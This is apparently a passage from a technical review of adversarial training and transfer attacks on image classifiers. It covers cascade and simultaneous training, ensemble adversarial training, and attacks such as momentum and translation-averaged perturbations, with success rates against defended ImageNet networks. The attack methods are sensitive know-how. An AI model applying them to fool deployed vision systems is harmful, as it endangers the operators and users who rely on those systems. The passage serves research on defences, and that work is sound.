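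*Defense That Attacks* found the same affinity on ImageNet in 2025, averaging over 32 pairs of networks for each combination of training types. At ε = 16/255, adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy on examples from ordinary networks and only 13.16% on examples from other adversarially trained ones. The gap was much smaller for ordinary targets, which kept 32.88% and 26.58% respectively.

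Na and colleagues used this affinity in three steps:

1. Train a network with single-step adversarial training and freeze it.
2. Compute iterative FGSM examples on it from the training images, at budgets from 1 to 16 brightness levels out of 255.
3. Train a second network from scratch on clean images, these iterative examples and one-step examples computed on itself.

The second network thus learns from multi-step examples without the need to run a multi-step attack on it. Na and colleagues started both networks from the same initial parameters because they wanted the source network's examples to match the second network's weaknesses as closely as possible. They had found that perturbations from differently initialised networks became less correlated as the networks got deeper.

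They combined this with a penalty called pivot loss, which doesn't need a second network:

$$L_{pivot} = \|E(x_{adv}) - E(x)\|_2^2$$

E(x) is the network's internal representation of the image just before the final classification step. Training keeps the clean image's representation fixed and moves the adversarial image's representation towards it. The frozen source network was always trained with pivot loss, even when the second network was not.

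The table compares 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. All figures are accuracies, and budgets are in brightness levels out of 255. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a strong white-box attack that uses optimisation to search for a small successful perturbation. Na and colleagues ran it on 100 images. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on iterative examples from seven separately trained networks, one ordinary and six with the different defences.

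| Training | Clean | White-box FGSM, ε = 16 | White-box iterative FGSM, ε = 4 | Carlini-Wagner, ε = 4 | Worst transfer attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 92.3% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4% | 27.9% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 6% | 54.7% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 5% | 56.4% |
| Single-step, pivot loss | 92.3% | 91.6% | 20.9% | 7% | 39.6% |
| Ensemble, pivot loss | 91.3% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 16% | 67.7% |
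| Cascade, pivot loss | 91.5% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 15% | 63.9% |

Cascade training did better than ensemble training against iterative FGSM, by 12.3 percentage points without pivot loss and 4.2 with it. The advantage disappeared under the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the two methods differed by one image in 100. The gain against iterative FGSM may also have little to do with using a defended network as the source. Cascade training added iterative examples, while ensemble training added only one-step examples, so the second network might have learned to resist the kind of attack it had seen. Na and colleagues did not test iterative examples from an undefended source.

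Against transfer attacks, cascade training did slightly better than ensemble training without pivot loss and slightly worse with it. The original pattern was also much weaker in these deeper networks. The single-step-trained network kept 73.2% accuracy on examples from another network with the same training, compared with 70.5% on examples from an ordinary one. Sources with ensemble training produced the most damaging attack on five of the six defended networks. An ordinary source did the most damage to the sixth, the cascade network without pivot loss, so training on a defended source had left it weaker against ordinary sources, where ensemble training was strong. Na and colleagues suggest using both kinds of source, which would bring back some of the work of pre-training several networks.

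Cascade training was one of the two defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that did not rely on masked gradients. The paper could not lower the accuracy claimed for cascade training, partly because Na and colleagues had already tested it with a strong attack. But at ε = 0.015, about four brightness levels, cascade training kept only 15% to 16% accuracy using multi-step examples from another network, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, which uses multi-step examples from the network itself.

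### Simultaneous training

A frozen source has a fixed set of weaknesses, and the network in training can learn to resist those without becoming robust more generally. Liao tried to avoid this by letting the source learn too. The method starts with two networks, A and B, that have already learned the task from clean images. For each batch:

1. Compute one set of adversarial examples on A and another on B, using their current parameters.
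2. Compute A's loss on the clean images and on B's examples, with the correct labels.
3. Compute B's loss on the clean images and on A's examples, with the correct labels.
4. Update A to lower its loss, and B to lower its own.

The main part of the two losses is

$$L_A = L(\theta_A, x, y) + r\,L(\theta_A, x^{adv}_B, y)$$

$$L_B = L(\theta_B, x, y) + r\,L(\theta_B, x^{adv}_A, y)$$

where r sets the weight of the adversarial examples. Liao made these examples with Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack, at ε = 16/256 with half the budget spent on the random step. Both networks keep changing, so their examples can't be computed once and stored, as a frozen source's can. In return, one training run gives two defended networks.

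Neither loss includes the network's own examples. Liao left them out to avoid gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues had traced to training on a network's own one-step examples. A's update does not change $\theta_B$, so A can lower its loss on B's examples only by classifying them correctly, as with a frozen source. Weakening B's examples would not lower B's loss either, because they appear only in A's loss. Neither loss therefore rewards gradient masking. *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead generates the examples from the target network and a guidance network together.

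If B stopped changing, the method would become ensemble adversarial training with one source and no examples from A itself. Because B keeps changing, its perturbations should be more varied, but B is still a different network, so A never trains on the perturbations that do the most damage to A.

In networks without batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, clean and adversarial images can produce differently distributed features. Liao added a third term to each loss to address this. A small classifier learns to tell the two kinds of features apart, and the main network learns to make that harder. The technique comes from the field of domain adaptation, as does Tramèr and colleagues' theorem.

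### Results on faces

Liao tested the method on Adience, which contains 26,580 photographs of faces, each labelled with one of eight age groups. The two networks were VGG16, a convolutional network without batch normalisation, and ResNet50, both pretrained on faces. The task is difficult even without an attack. Before adversarial training, VGG16 had 56.73% clean accuracy and ResNet50 had 59.08%. The table gives accuracy at ε = 16/256.

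| Network | Source of the examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet50 | 35.39% | 52.40% |
| ResNet50 | VGG16 | 16.25% | 43.25% |
| VGG16 | Itself | 4.30% | 7.22% |
| ResNet50 | Itself | 8.79% | 12.56% |

After training, VGG16 was almost as accurate on its peer's examples as on clean images, where its accuracy was 56.29%. ResNet50 improved more on its peer's examples but lost more accuracy elsewhere, and its clean accuracy was 51.77%. White-box accuracy, measured on attacks that use the network's own parameters, rose by less than four percentage points for either network. Even after training, a one-step gradient attack of this kind reduced ResNet50's accuracy to the level of guessing uniformly among the eight age groups, which is 12.5%.

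The networks' adversarial examples were at least as damaging after training as before, so the gains did not come from weaker attacks. Liao tested an undefended Inception v3 on examples generated from each network before and after that network's training. Its accuracy fell from 14.49% to 14.32% on VGG16's examples and from 23.03% to 19.67% on ResNet50's. This is good evidence that excluding a network's own examples prevented gradient masking, at least under this one-step attack.

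Against a transfer attacker, a network's resistance to adversarial examples from a holdout model matters more than its resistance to those from its peer. Liao compared the method with a version of ensemble adversarial training that also excluded the network's own examples. The attacks on the defended networks came from a ResNet101 and an Inception ResNet v2, neither of which took part in training.

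| Defended network | Holdout model | ε | Undefended | Ensemble training | Simultaneous training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet101 | 16/256 | 31.29% | 35.87% | 37.40% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet101 | 16/256 | 22.59% | 25.84% | 29.19% |
| VGG16 | Inception ResNet v2 | 32/256 | 37.74% | 39.61% | 42.59% |
| ResNet50 | Inception ResNet v2 | 32/256 | 40.23% | 43.12% | 48.26% |

Simultaneous training was more accurate in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.1 points. It gained 5 to 8 points over no defence, far less than the 17 and 27 points the networks gained on their peers' examples, so most of the improvement was specific to the partner. PeerAiD, a later method, deliberately uses such specialisation by training a peer on the other network's adversarial examples so that the peer can serve as a teacher.

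Liao's comparison with ensemble training does not separate the effect of the exchange from that of the domain-adaptation term, so the changing source may not account for the whole advantage. The two tests with the largest budget are also harder to interpret. Liao shows a perturbed face at ε = 32/256 that looks younger than the original, so a network that assigns such a face to a younger age group is arguably not making a mistake.

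On ImageNet, simultaneous training had almost no advantage. Its top-1 error on examples from a holdout ResNet101 was 26.4%, compared with 27.0% for ensemble adversarial training. With 10,000 test images, that difference could be sampling noise. The 27.0% equals the error rate that Tramèr and colleagues published for their defended Inception ResNet v2 under the worst of 20 attacks from three holdout models. If Liao took the figure from there, the two numbers come from different tests. On MNIST, average error was slightly higher with simultaneous training, at 5.6% compared with 5.2%. Liao suggests that adversarial examples of faces may change faster during training, giving each network more variety to learn from, but did not test this.

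### How different the partners need to be

When Liao started both networks as the same ResNet50 with the same parameters, training diverged. He suggests that each network was effectively learning from white-box attacks on itself, with no way to mask the other's gradients. This explanation seems incomplete, because two exact copies that received the same batches and the same random steps would stay identical, and the procedure would reduce to single-step adversarial training, which normally converges. In practice the random steps would make the copies differ slightly, which may cause the instability.

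The failure shows that the separation between attacker and learner depends on the networks being different. Na and colleagues had recommended the same initial parameters for the source and defended networks, but their source was already trained and frozen, so the two could not change together during training.

Liao also paired the face-trained ResNet50 with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. With this partner instead of VGG16, the face-trained network was 2.42 points more accurate on examples from the holdout ResNet101 (31.61%), which is similar to the new partner, but 2.64 points less accurate on those from Inception ResNet v2 (45.62%). Training with more partners might protect against more attackers. Liao describes an extension in which several networks take turns as the source of examples, but leaves it for future work because it would require very small batches.

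### What it means to cancel a peer's attack

A small linear example shows how a network can learn to resist its peer without becoming more robust. Suppose the input has three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, all equal to 1, and the attacker may change each by up to ε = 0.4. A positive score is correct. Network A has weights (1, 1, 0), so FGSM on A lowers the first two values and produces the example (0.6, 0.6, 1). Network B's score is

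$$s_B = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_3 - 1.5$$

B scores 0.5 on the clean input. On A's example it scores 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.1, so B misclassifies it. The attack transfers because both networks rely on x₁.

Training on A's example tells B to raise this score. B can do so by moving all of its weight to x₃, the one input that A ignores:

$$s'_B = 2x_3 - 1.5$$

After the change, B scores 0.5 on both A's example and the clean input, so A's attack has no effect on B. But an attacker who knows B's weights can lower x₃ to 0.6, which reduces B's score to 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. Before the change, the best attack on B lowered both x₁ and x₃ and gave the same score, 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.3.

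These two numbers are equal because a white-box attack on a linear network lowers its score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For B, that sum is 2 both before the change (1.5 + 0.5) and after it, so the attack lowers B's score by 0.8 in both cases. An attack computed on A lowers B's score by only ε times the sum of B's weights, each multiplied by the sign of A's weight for the same input. That reduction fell from 0.6 to zero because B stopped using the inputs A relies on.

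The change can even make B more vulnerable to a third network's adversarial examples. If network C relies only on x₃, its example is (1, 1, 0.6).

| Network B | Clean input | A's example | C's example | White-box attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| After the change | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

C's example fools B only after the change. A loss that contains only the peer's examples rewards this change, but a loss on B's own examples would not have, because B's worst-case score stayed the same.

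Real networks are not linear, and Liao's networks did improve slightly under white-box attack. Still, this mechanism would produce the observed large gains on the peer's examples, smaller gains on holdout examples and almost no gains on each network's own examples. It also fits Nakkiran's finding that a network can have many weaknesses that no other network shares.

### Exchanging examples to keep networks different

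In *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition*, Qiao, Shen and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same exchange to make networks differ, rather than as a defence. They trained networks on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones using co-training, in which two classifiers learn partly from each other's predictions. This works only if the classifiers have learned different things, since identical networks make identical predictions. But co-training rewards them for agreeing on the unlabelled images, so they can end up nearly the same.

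To keep them apart, Qiao and colleagues added a loss on exchanged adversarial examples:

$$L_{dif} = H\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(g_1(x))\big) + H\big(p_2(x),\, p_1(g_2(x))\big)$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' predicted probabilities, g₁(x) and g₂(x) are FGSM examples computed on the first and second network, and H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the second distribution matches the first. Each network learns to classify the other's adversarial example the way the other classified the clean image. The targets are predictions, so the method needs no labels. If each network resists the examples that fool the other, the two must make different mistakes.

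On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training without this loss collapsed after about 400 passes through the data. Validation accuracy dropped suddenly, and the loss on exchanged examples, which Qiao and colleagues still measured, jumped. They conclude that examples that fooled one network had begun to fool the other. With the exchange, training did not collapse, and a single network had 3.61% error on ordinary SVHN test images with 1,000 labelled training images. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the error was 9.03%, compared with 10.55% for the best earlier method they list.

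These are all error rates on clean images. Qiao and colleagues report no robust accuracy, so their results are little evidence of how well the exchange works as a defence. They do support the idea that training on a peer's examples makes two networks differ more, as B moved away from A in the linear example.

### One source for several networks

In *An adversarial training method for enhancing the robustness of deep neural networks* (2023), Ali, Raza and Gan tested a simpler method in which the networks do not exchange examples. They trained three ResNets, with 18, 50 and 101 layers, on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of cat and dog photographs. They then computed FGSM examples on ResNet18 at ε = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, added them to the training data and retrained all three networks. The added examples stay fixed. For ResNet50 and ResNet101, the method is close to ensemble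 adversarial training with one source network and no examples from the network being trained.

Ali and colleagues write that they chose ResNet18 as the source because the attacks affected it most, but their results don't support this. Averaged over the three budgets, ResNet18 was the most accurate of the three networks under attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ResNet101 was the least accurate on the cats-and-dogs dataset.

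The retraining also included ordinary image augmentation, such as rotating, cropping and brightening the images or adding random noise. Ali and colleagues ran a control with augmentation but no adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy under FGSM for each dataset, averaged over the three networks and three budgets.

| Dataset | Before retraining | Augmentation only | Augmentation and ResNet18's examples |
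|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 39.5% | 61.2% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.0% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 31.1% | 30.1% | 57.5% |

Augmentation alone produced about half of the total gain on MNIST (21.7 of 41.2 points) and CIFAR-10 (7.8 of 14.4). On cats and dogs it slightly lowered accuracy, so all of the gain came from adding the adversarial examples, but the final accuracy of 57.5% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

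Compared with augmentation alone, adding ResNet18's adversarial examples raised average accuracy on MNIST by 29.6 points for ResNet18, 11.7 for ResNet50 and 17.1 for ResNet101. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 gained least, at 4.6 points, compared with 9.6 for ResNet50 and 5.8 for ResNet101. As Ali and colleagues claim, the examples helped networks other than the one that produced them. However, they did not retrain either ResNet50 or ResNet101 on its own FGSM examples, so the results don't show whether a network gains more from another network's examples than from its own.

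It's also unclear what kind of attack the final figures measure. Ali and colleagues present the method as a defence against white-box attacks and write that they exposed the retrained networks to the attacks "again", but they don't say whether they recomputed the test examples using the retrained networks' gradients. If they reused the old examples, the test was a transfer attack from earlier versions of the same networks, and the true white-box accuracy could be much lower. If they recomputed them, the figures are white-box results, but only against FGSM.

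FGSM seems to have been a weak test here. An attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller perturbation, so a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists this among its checks for masked gradients. On cats and dogs, however, the original ResNet101's accuracy rose from 4.73% at ε = 0.01 to 41.21% at ε = 0.03, and the retrained network's rose from 59.94% to 66.81%. In both networks, one large step evidently overshot perturbations that a smaller step would have found. PGD's smaller steps would avoid this problem, but Ali and colleagues tested no iterative attack.

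## 2017 to 2026: stronger transfer attacks against these defences

Tramèr and colleagues released their ensemble-trained ImageNet networks in 2017, and attack researchers still use three of them as standard targets: two Inception v3 networks (one trained with three sources, the other with four) and the Inception ResNet v2. When released, the networks resisted most known transfer attacks. By 2019, an attack computed on four ordinary networks fooled each of the three on at least 78% of images. These tests usually allow perturbations of up to 16/255, about the largest used in the networks' training.

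### The NIPS 2017 competition

The first large test was a competition that Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Each attack received a set of images and could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. It could not query the defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all images and attacks.

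The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, entered as a baseline, came first among 70 defences in the first development round, in August 2017. It scored 95.3%, and the next defence scored 89.9%. However, the images were deliberately easy. The organisers had labelled new photographs with a pre-trained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which favours photographs that such networks already classify correctly. Without attacks, the baseline's accuracy was 97.9% on these images, compared with 79.8% on the usual ImageNet test set. The attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points on average.

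A defence can also have high average accuracy across attacks but fail completely against one of them. Of the 156 attacks submitted to the final round, 65 aimed at a specific wrong class, and these were much weaker than attacks designed to cause any error. After the final round, in October, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that damaged it most.

| Defence | Rank among 107 | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
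|---|---|---|---|
| Denoisers with four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the ensemble-trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random perturbation, then the ensemble-trained network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The highest worst-case accuracy of any defence was 53.6%. The baseline's worst-case accuracy of 1.9% is weak evidence about transfer, because its parameters became public after the first round and participants could then run white-box attacks on it.

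Tramèr and colleagues observe that defences using ensemble adversarial training did better against the worst attack, but the table is weak evidence that the training itself was the cause. The winning defence also used this training, in two of its four networks according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). The random changes to the image seem a likelier cause, since a perturbation fitted to the released network would work less well on a randomly altered image.

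The best attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, but for every attack there was at least one defence that it fooled on no more than 34.1% of images.

### Reducing overfitting to the source network

The original tests of ensemble training included iterative attacks, but these did less damage than FGSM because they transferred poorly. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explains this by comparing the search for an adversarial example to the training of a model. The source network corresponds to the training data, and transfer to another network corresponds to generalisation. FGSM underfits because it relies on one linear extrapolation. An iterative attack overfits because it follows the source's loss so closely that it can end in a small region that only the source misclassifies.

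Their measurements fit this account. With an ordinary Inception v3 as the source and a budget of 16/255, FGSM fooled the source on 72.3% of images and an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 on 26.2%. The iterative attack fooled the source on every image but the Inception ResNet v2 on only 19.9%. Its success against other networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) offers a more recent, geometric explanation, based on the hypothesis that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Near that surface, different networks tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Ordinary gradient steps move away from it into regions where the boundaries are less similar.

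Researchers reduced the overfitting in four main ways, which an attacker can combine.

Dong and colleagues' momentum attack accumulates the gradients from earlier steps and moves in their combined direction, so local curvature in the source model's loss has less influence. Its successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions than the plain iterative attack's. Success against the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 rose from 19.9% to 48.0%, while success against the source model stayed at 100%. It won both attack tracks of the competition.

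In 2018, Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed computing the gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it depends less on how the source model responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. Xie's team had already used the same transformations in a defence that came second in the competition.

**Translation averaging.** Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, found that ordinary networks base their decisions on similar regions of an image, while defended networks use different ones. To make a perturbation depend less on the regions the source network uses, they averaged its effect over many slightly shifted copies of the image. Convolutional networks respond almost identically to an image shifted by a few pixels, so blurring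 a single gradient gives nearly the same result as averaging the gradients of all the copies, and it adds little computation.

Blurring also makes the perturbations smoother, which may have helped the attack succeed because ensemble training had used only unblurred one-step perturbations. The experiments do not separate this effect from the one Dong and colleagues intended.

An attacker can combine the class scores of several source networks and attack the combination, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Using a momentum attack on three ordinary networks, Dong and colleagues fooled a fourth ordinary network on between 69.6% and 87.9% of images, depending on which network they held out.

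### Success rates on the ensemble-trained networks

Attack papers usually report a success rate, the share of perturbed images that the target misclassifies, so a higher figure is worse for the defence. The table gives Dong and colleagues' 2019 results on 1,000 images from the competition, with each pixel changed by at most 16/255. The single-source attacks use an ordinary Inception ResNet v2. The four-source attacks add an ordinary Inception v3, an Inception v4 and a 152-layer ResNet.

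| Attack | Sources | Inception v3, three-source training | Inception v3, four-source training | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One | 18.0% | 17.2% | 10.2% |
| Momentum | One | 31.3% | 27.2% | 19.7% |
| Input variation | One | 41.2% | 40.0% | 27.9% |
| Input variation and translation averaging | One | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| FGSM | Four | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
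| Momentum | Four | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Input variation | Four | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Input variation and translation averaging | Four | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Translation averaging made the largest difference on the defended Inception ResNet v2, raising the success rate by about 32 percentage points whether the attack used one source model or four. The strongest four-source attack averaged an 82% success rate against eight defences, including the competition's top three.

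Attacks have improved more since 2017 than the multi-source figures alone suggest. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues attacked each of the three ensemble-trained networks using six source networks, also at 16/255, and succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images. But those six included the other two ensemble-trained networks. The 2019 attack used only ordinary networks and was about two to three times as successful, so the attacker no longer needed access to a similar defence. With a single ordinary source, the momentum attack had succeeded on 7.8% to 26.1% of images in 2017.

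The defended Inception ResNet v2 had trained partly on one-step adversarial examples from an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, yet a 2019 attack computed on such a network still fooled it on 59.5% of images. Resistance to one kind of adversarial example evidently gives limited protection against other kinds, even when they come from the same architecture.

Later attacks succeeded more often. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) attacked seven networks, using four of them as sources. Its improved attacks fooled the other three on 95.0% to 98.9% of images. Those three were presumably the ensemble-trained networks usually included in this set of seven. The paper's averages of 98.6% and above include the four source networks, on which the attacks were white-box.

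In 2025, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* reported success rates of 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% against the three networks, using two source models, an ordinary Inception v3 and an Inception v4. If both papers used the customary budget of 16/255, attacks using two source models in 2025 did slightly better than those using four in 2019, while attacks using four had already come close to complete success by 2022.

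These rates may overstate how well the same attacks would work elsewhere. The three targets all belong to the Inception family, as do most of the sources. Researchers have also developed attacks against these three networks for eight years and may have tuned their methods to them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) still tests on them, at the smaller budget of 8/255. Dong and colleagues found that transfer success between ordinary networks grew roughly in proportion to the budget.

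Attacks transfer less reliably between different architectures. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, finds that multi-source attacks work consistently well on convolutional networks but less consistently on transformers, a newer type of network. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a momentum attack computed on a ResNet-50 fooled ConViT, a transformer-based network, only 13.7% of the time. A difference in architecture can therefore block as many transferred examples as ensemble training did in 2017.

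Varying the input also weakens this protection. When Liang and colleagues computed the attack on copies of the image distorted as if seen from different viewpoints, its success rate against ConViT rose to 49.3%. More flexible distortions did not work better, and elastic warping, which bends the image irregularly, reached only 23.0%.

### The theorem's condition on attacker strength

The theorem behind ensemble adversarial training gives a useful bound only for future attacks that resemble the training attacks. The attacks from 2019 onwards are much stronger on average and produce different kinds of perturbation, so their success does not refute the theorem.

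These results show how loose the bound has to be. FGSM on four ordinary networks resembles the attacks used in training, and it gave the defended Inception ResNet v2 an error rate of 13.4%. The strongest 2019 attack gave 78.0% on the same images. If 13.4% approximates the training error, the gap between training and future error is about 0.65, where the largest possible gap is 1. The bound's right-hand side must be at least 0.65 to cover that gap, so the bound can hold even when the network misclassifies most images.

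A defender could not have found this out in advance either, because calculating the bound requires examples from the future attack. In practice, a defender using the theorem still has to judge which attacks will appear. Tramèr and colleagues based their judgement on 20 varied attacks, which predated the methods that made iterative examples transfer well.

### Whether transfer robustness still raises the attacker's cost

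Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to resist attackers who neither have the network's parameters nor query it. Defenders can argue that even an imperfect defence makes such attacks take more effort, and the 2017 momentum results support this. With one ordinary Inception ResNet v2 as the source and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the momentum attack fooled an ordinary Inception v3 on 69.8% of images, but one with three-source ensemble training on only 26.1%. To succeed more often, the attacker needed more sources or better methods.

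Those improvements took little computation. In the competition, the FGSM baseline took 17 seconds to process 100 images and fooled the defences 34.6% of the time. The winning attack took 423 seconds and reached 78.2%, but the fourth-placed attack reached 76.9% in only 76 seconds, less than a second per image. For ImageNet, an attacker can also download the source networks. A task with no public networks or data would take more work, because the attacker would have to build a suitable source.

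Some evidence suggests that the defence resists other kinds of attack. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues (2018), who trained a separate network to generate adversarial examples. Ensemble adversarial training withstood these examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often better than training on iterative attacks did. The result covers only small images, and the examples were made without using the target's gradients.

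Query-based attacks are a harder test of the argument that these defences make attacks take more effort, because they can work without a surrogate network. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the target, then either estimates the target's gradient from the confidence scores it returns or uses its answers to train a substitute network. Kurakin and colleagues point out that this training brings the substitute's decision boundaries closer to the target's, so examples transfer more often than they would from an independently trained network.

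Ensemble adversarial training left the ImageNet networks vulnerable to white-box attack, so it should do little to stop an attacker who can estimate the gradient well. It may even have made an accurate estimate more useful, because it reduced gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues did not test an attack that estimates the gradient.

The remaining obstacle is the number of queries. An Inception network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or about 268,000 values, so measuring the slope separately for each value requires at least that many queries per image. Dong and colleagues consider such attacks impractical in real applications because they usually need so many queries. But some searches need fewer. The Square Attack in AutoAttack, for example, is limited to 5,000 queries per image.

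Hiding the confidence scores prevents this direct estimate of the gradient, but some attacks locate the boundary between classes from the predicted labels alone. An operator can also limit queries, and a network inside a larger system such as a self-driving car may not accept outside queries at all. These restrictions hinder attackers however the network was trained, but they don't make the ensemble-trained network itself harder to fool.

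## 2019 to 2025: ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

A network that learns to resist a peer's adversarial examples can keep just as many weaknesses as before, but this may not matter in an ensemble, because the combined prediction can stay correct when a perturbation fools one sub-model but not the others. From 2019 onwards, several groups trained sub-models to have different weaknesses, hoping that no single perturbation would fool enough of them to change the combined prediction. Some of these ensembles resisted transfer attacks much better than ordinary ones, but their white-box robustness was often far lower than it appeared in the first tests. The ensembles most robust to white-box attacks also used adversarial training.

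### How a vote can fail

Suppose three networks vote on an input with three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, all equal to 1. The attacker may change each value by up to ε = 0.4, and a positive score is correct. Each network relies on a different value:

$$s_A = x_1 - 0.7, \qquad s_B = x_2 - 0.7, \qquad s_C = x_3 - 0.7$$

| Values the attacker lowers | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
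| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Correct, 3–0 |
| x₁ | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Correct, 2–1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | Wrong, 2–1 |

The three networks have no weaknesses in common. Their gradients are at right angles, and an attack on one has no effect on the other two. The vote still fails, because the ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can lower both x₁ and x₂ by the full budget. Averaging the scores also fails, because the attacker can lower all three values and bring the average to −0.1.

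With a Euclidean budget of 0.4, the attacker would have to divide the change between x₁ and x₂. Each would fall by about 0.28, and both networks would stay correct, each with a score of 0.02. If the budget is per pixel and the networks are linear, different weaknesses hinder the attacker only where fooling one network requires raising a pixel and fooling another requires lowering it.

A transfer attack is harder, because the attacker can't see which values the sub-models use. The attacker's surrogate has to share weaknesses with two of the three sub-models. If there are more than two classes, those two must also predict the same wrong class to outvote the third.

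In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested EMPIR, a defence in which three networks vote. One network has ordinary numerical precision, and the other two use two or four bits for each weight. A PGD attack on the average of the three networks' probabilities cut EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, even though the attack tried to fool all three networks when fooling two would have been enough.

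### Spreading out the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to stop the members of an ensemble from agreeing on a wrong class. Earlier work on ensembles had encouraged members to make different errors, which suits weak classifiers. Accurate neural networks make few errors on their training data, so forcing them to make different ones would lower their accuracy. Pang and colleagues therefore diversified only the probabilities that members assigned to the wrong classes.

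Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each network's list of probabilities for a training image, deletes the entry for the correct class and rescales the rest to length 1. These lists form the columns of a matrix $\tilde{M}$, and the ensemble's diversity is

$$\mathbb{ED} = \det(\tilde{M}^{\top}\tilde{M})$$

This is the squared volume that the lists span. It is 0 if two networks give the wrong classes the same relative probabilities, and 1 if all the lists are at right angles to each other. Since probabilities can't be negative, the lists are at right angles only when no wrong class has a positive probability in more than one network. With ten classes and three networks, for instance, each network could give positive probability to a different three of the nine wrong classes.

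The full training loss for K networks is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k - \alpha\,H(\mathcal{F}) - \beta\,\log \mathbb{ED}$$

Here $L_k$ is the cross-entropy of network k, $\mathcal{F}$ is the average of the networks' predictions, and H is its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The constants α and β weight the two added terms. Pang and colleagues prove that, without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the best solution. Cross-entropy alone pushes the correct class's probability to 1, which leaves nothing to distribute among the wrong classes. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, so the diversity term can affect how it is distributed.

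The argument for robustness is that a perturbation that pushes one network towards one wrong class will push another towards a different one. But the added terms apply to predictions on the training images, so unless the defender combines ADP with adversarial training, the loss does not directly control what the networks predict after an attacker has changed the image.

### Separating the gradients

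Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients instead. Because adversarial examples transfer more easily between networks with similar gradients, they penalised that similarity. They measured it by the cosine of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The gradient alignment loss combines the cosines of every pair of networks:

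$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log\left(\sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\big)\right)$$

The exponentials give the most similar pairs the greatest weight, so GAL is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine similarity in the ensemble. Training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λ·GAL. A larger λ makes the networks more diverse but lowers clean accuracy. The networks also need leaky ReLU activations, because ordinary ReLU sets many gradient entries to zero, leaving few that training can adjust to reduce GAL.

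Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. They attacked ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from a separately trained ensemble of the same architecture. The table gives accuracies for a small convolutional network under the momentum attack that won the 2017 competition.

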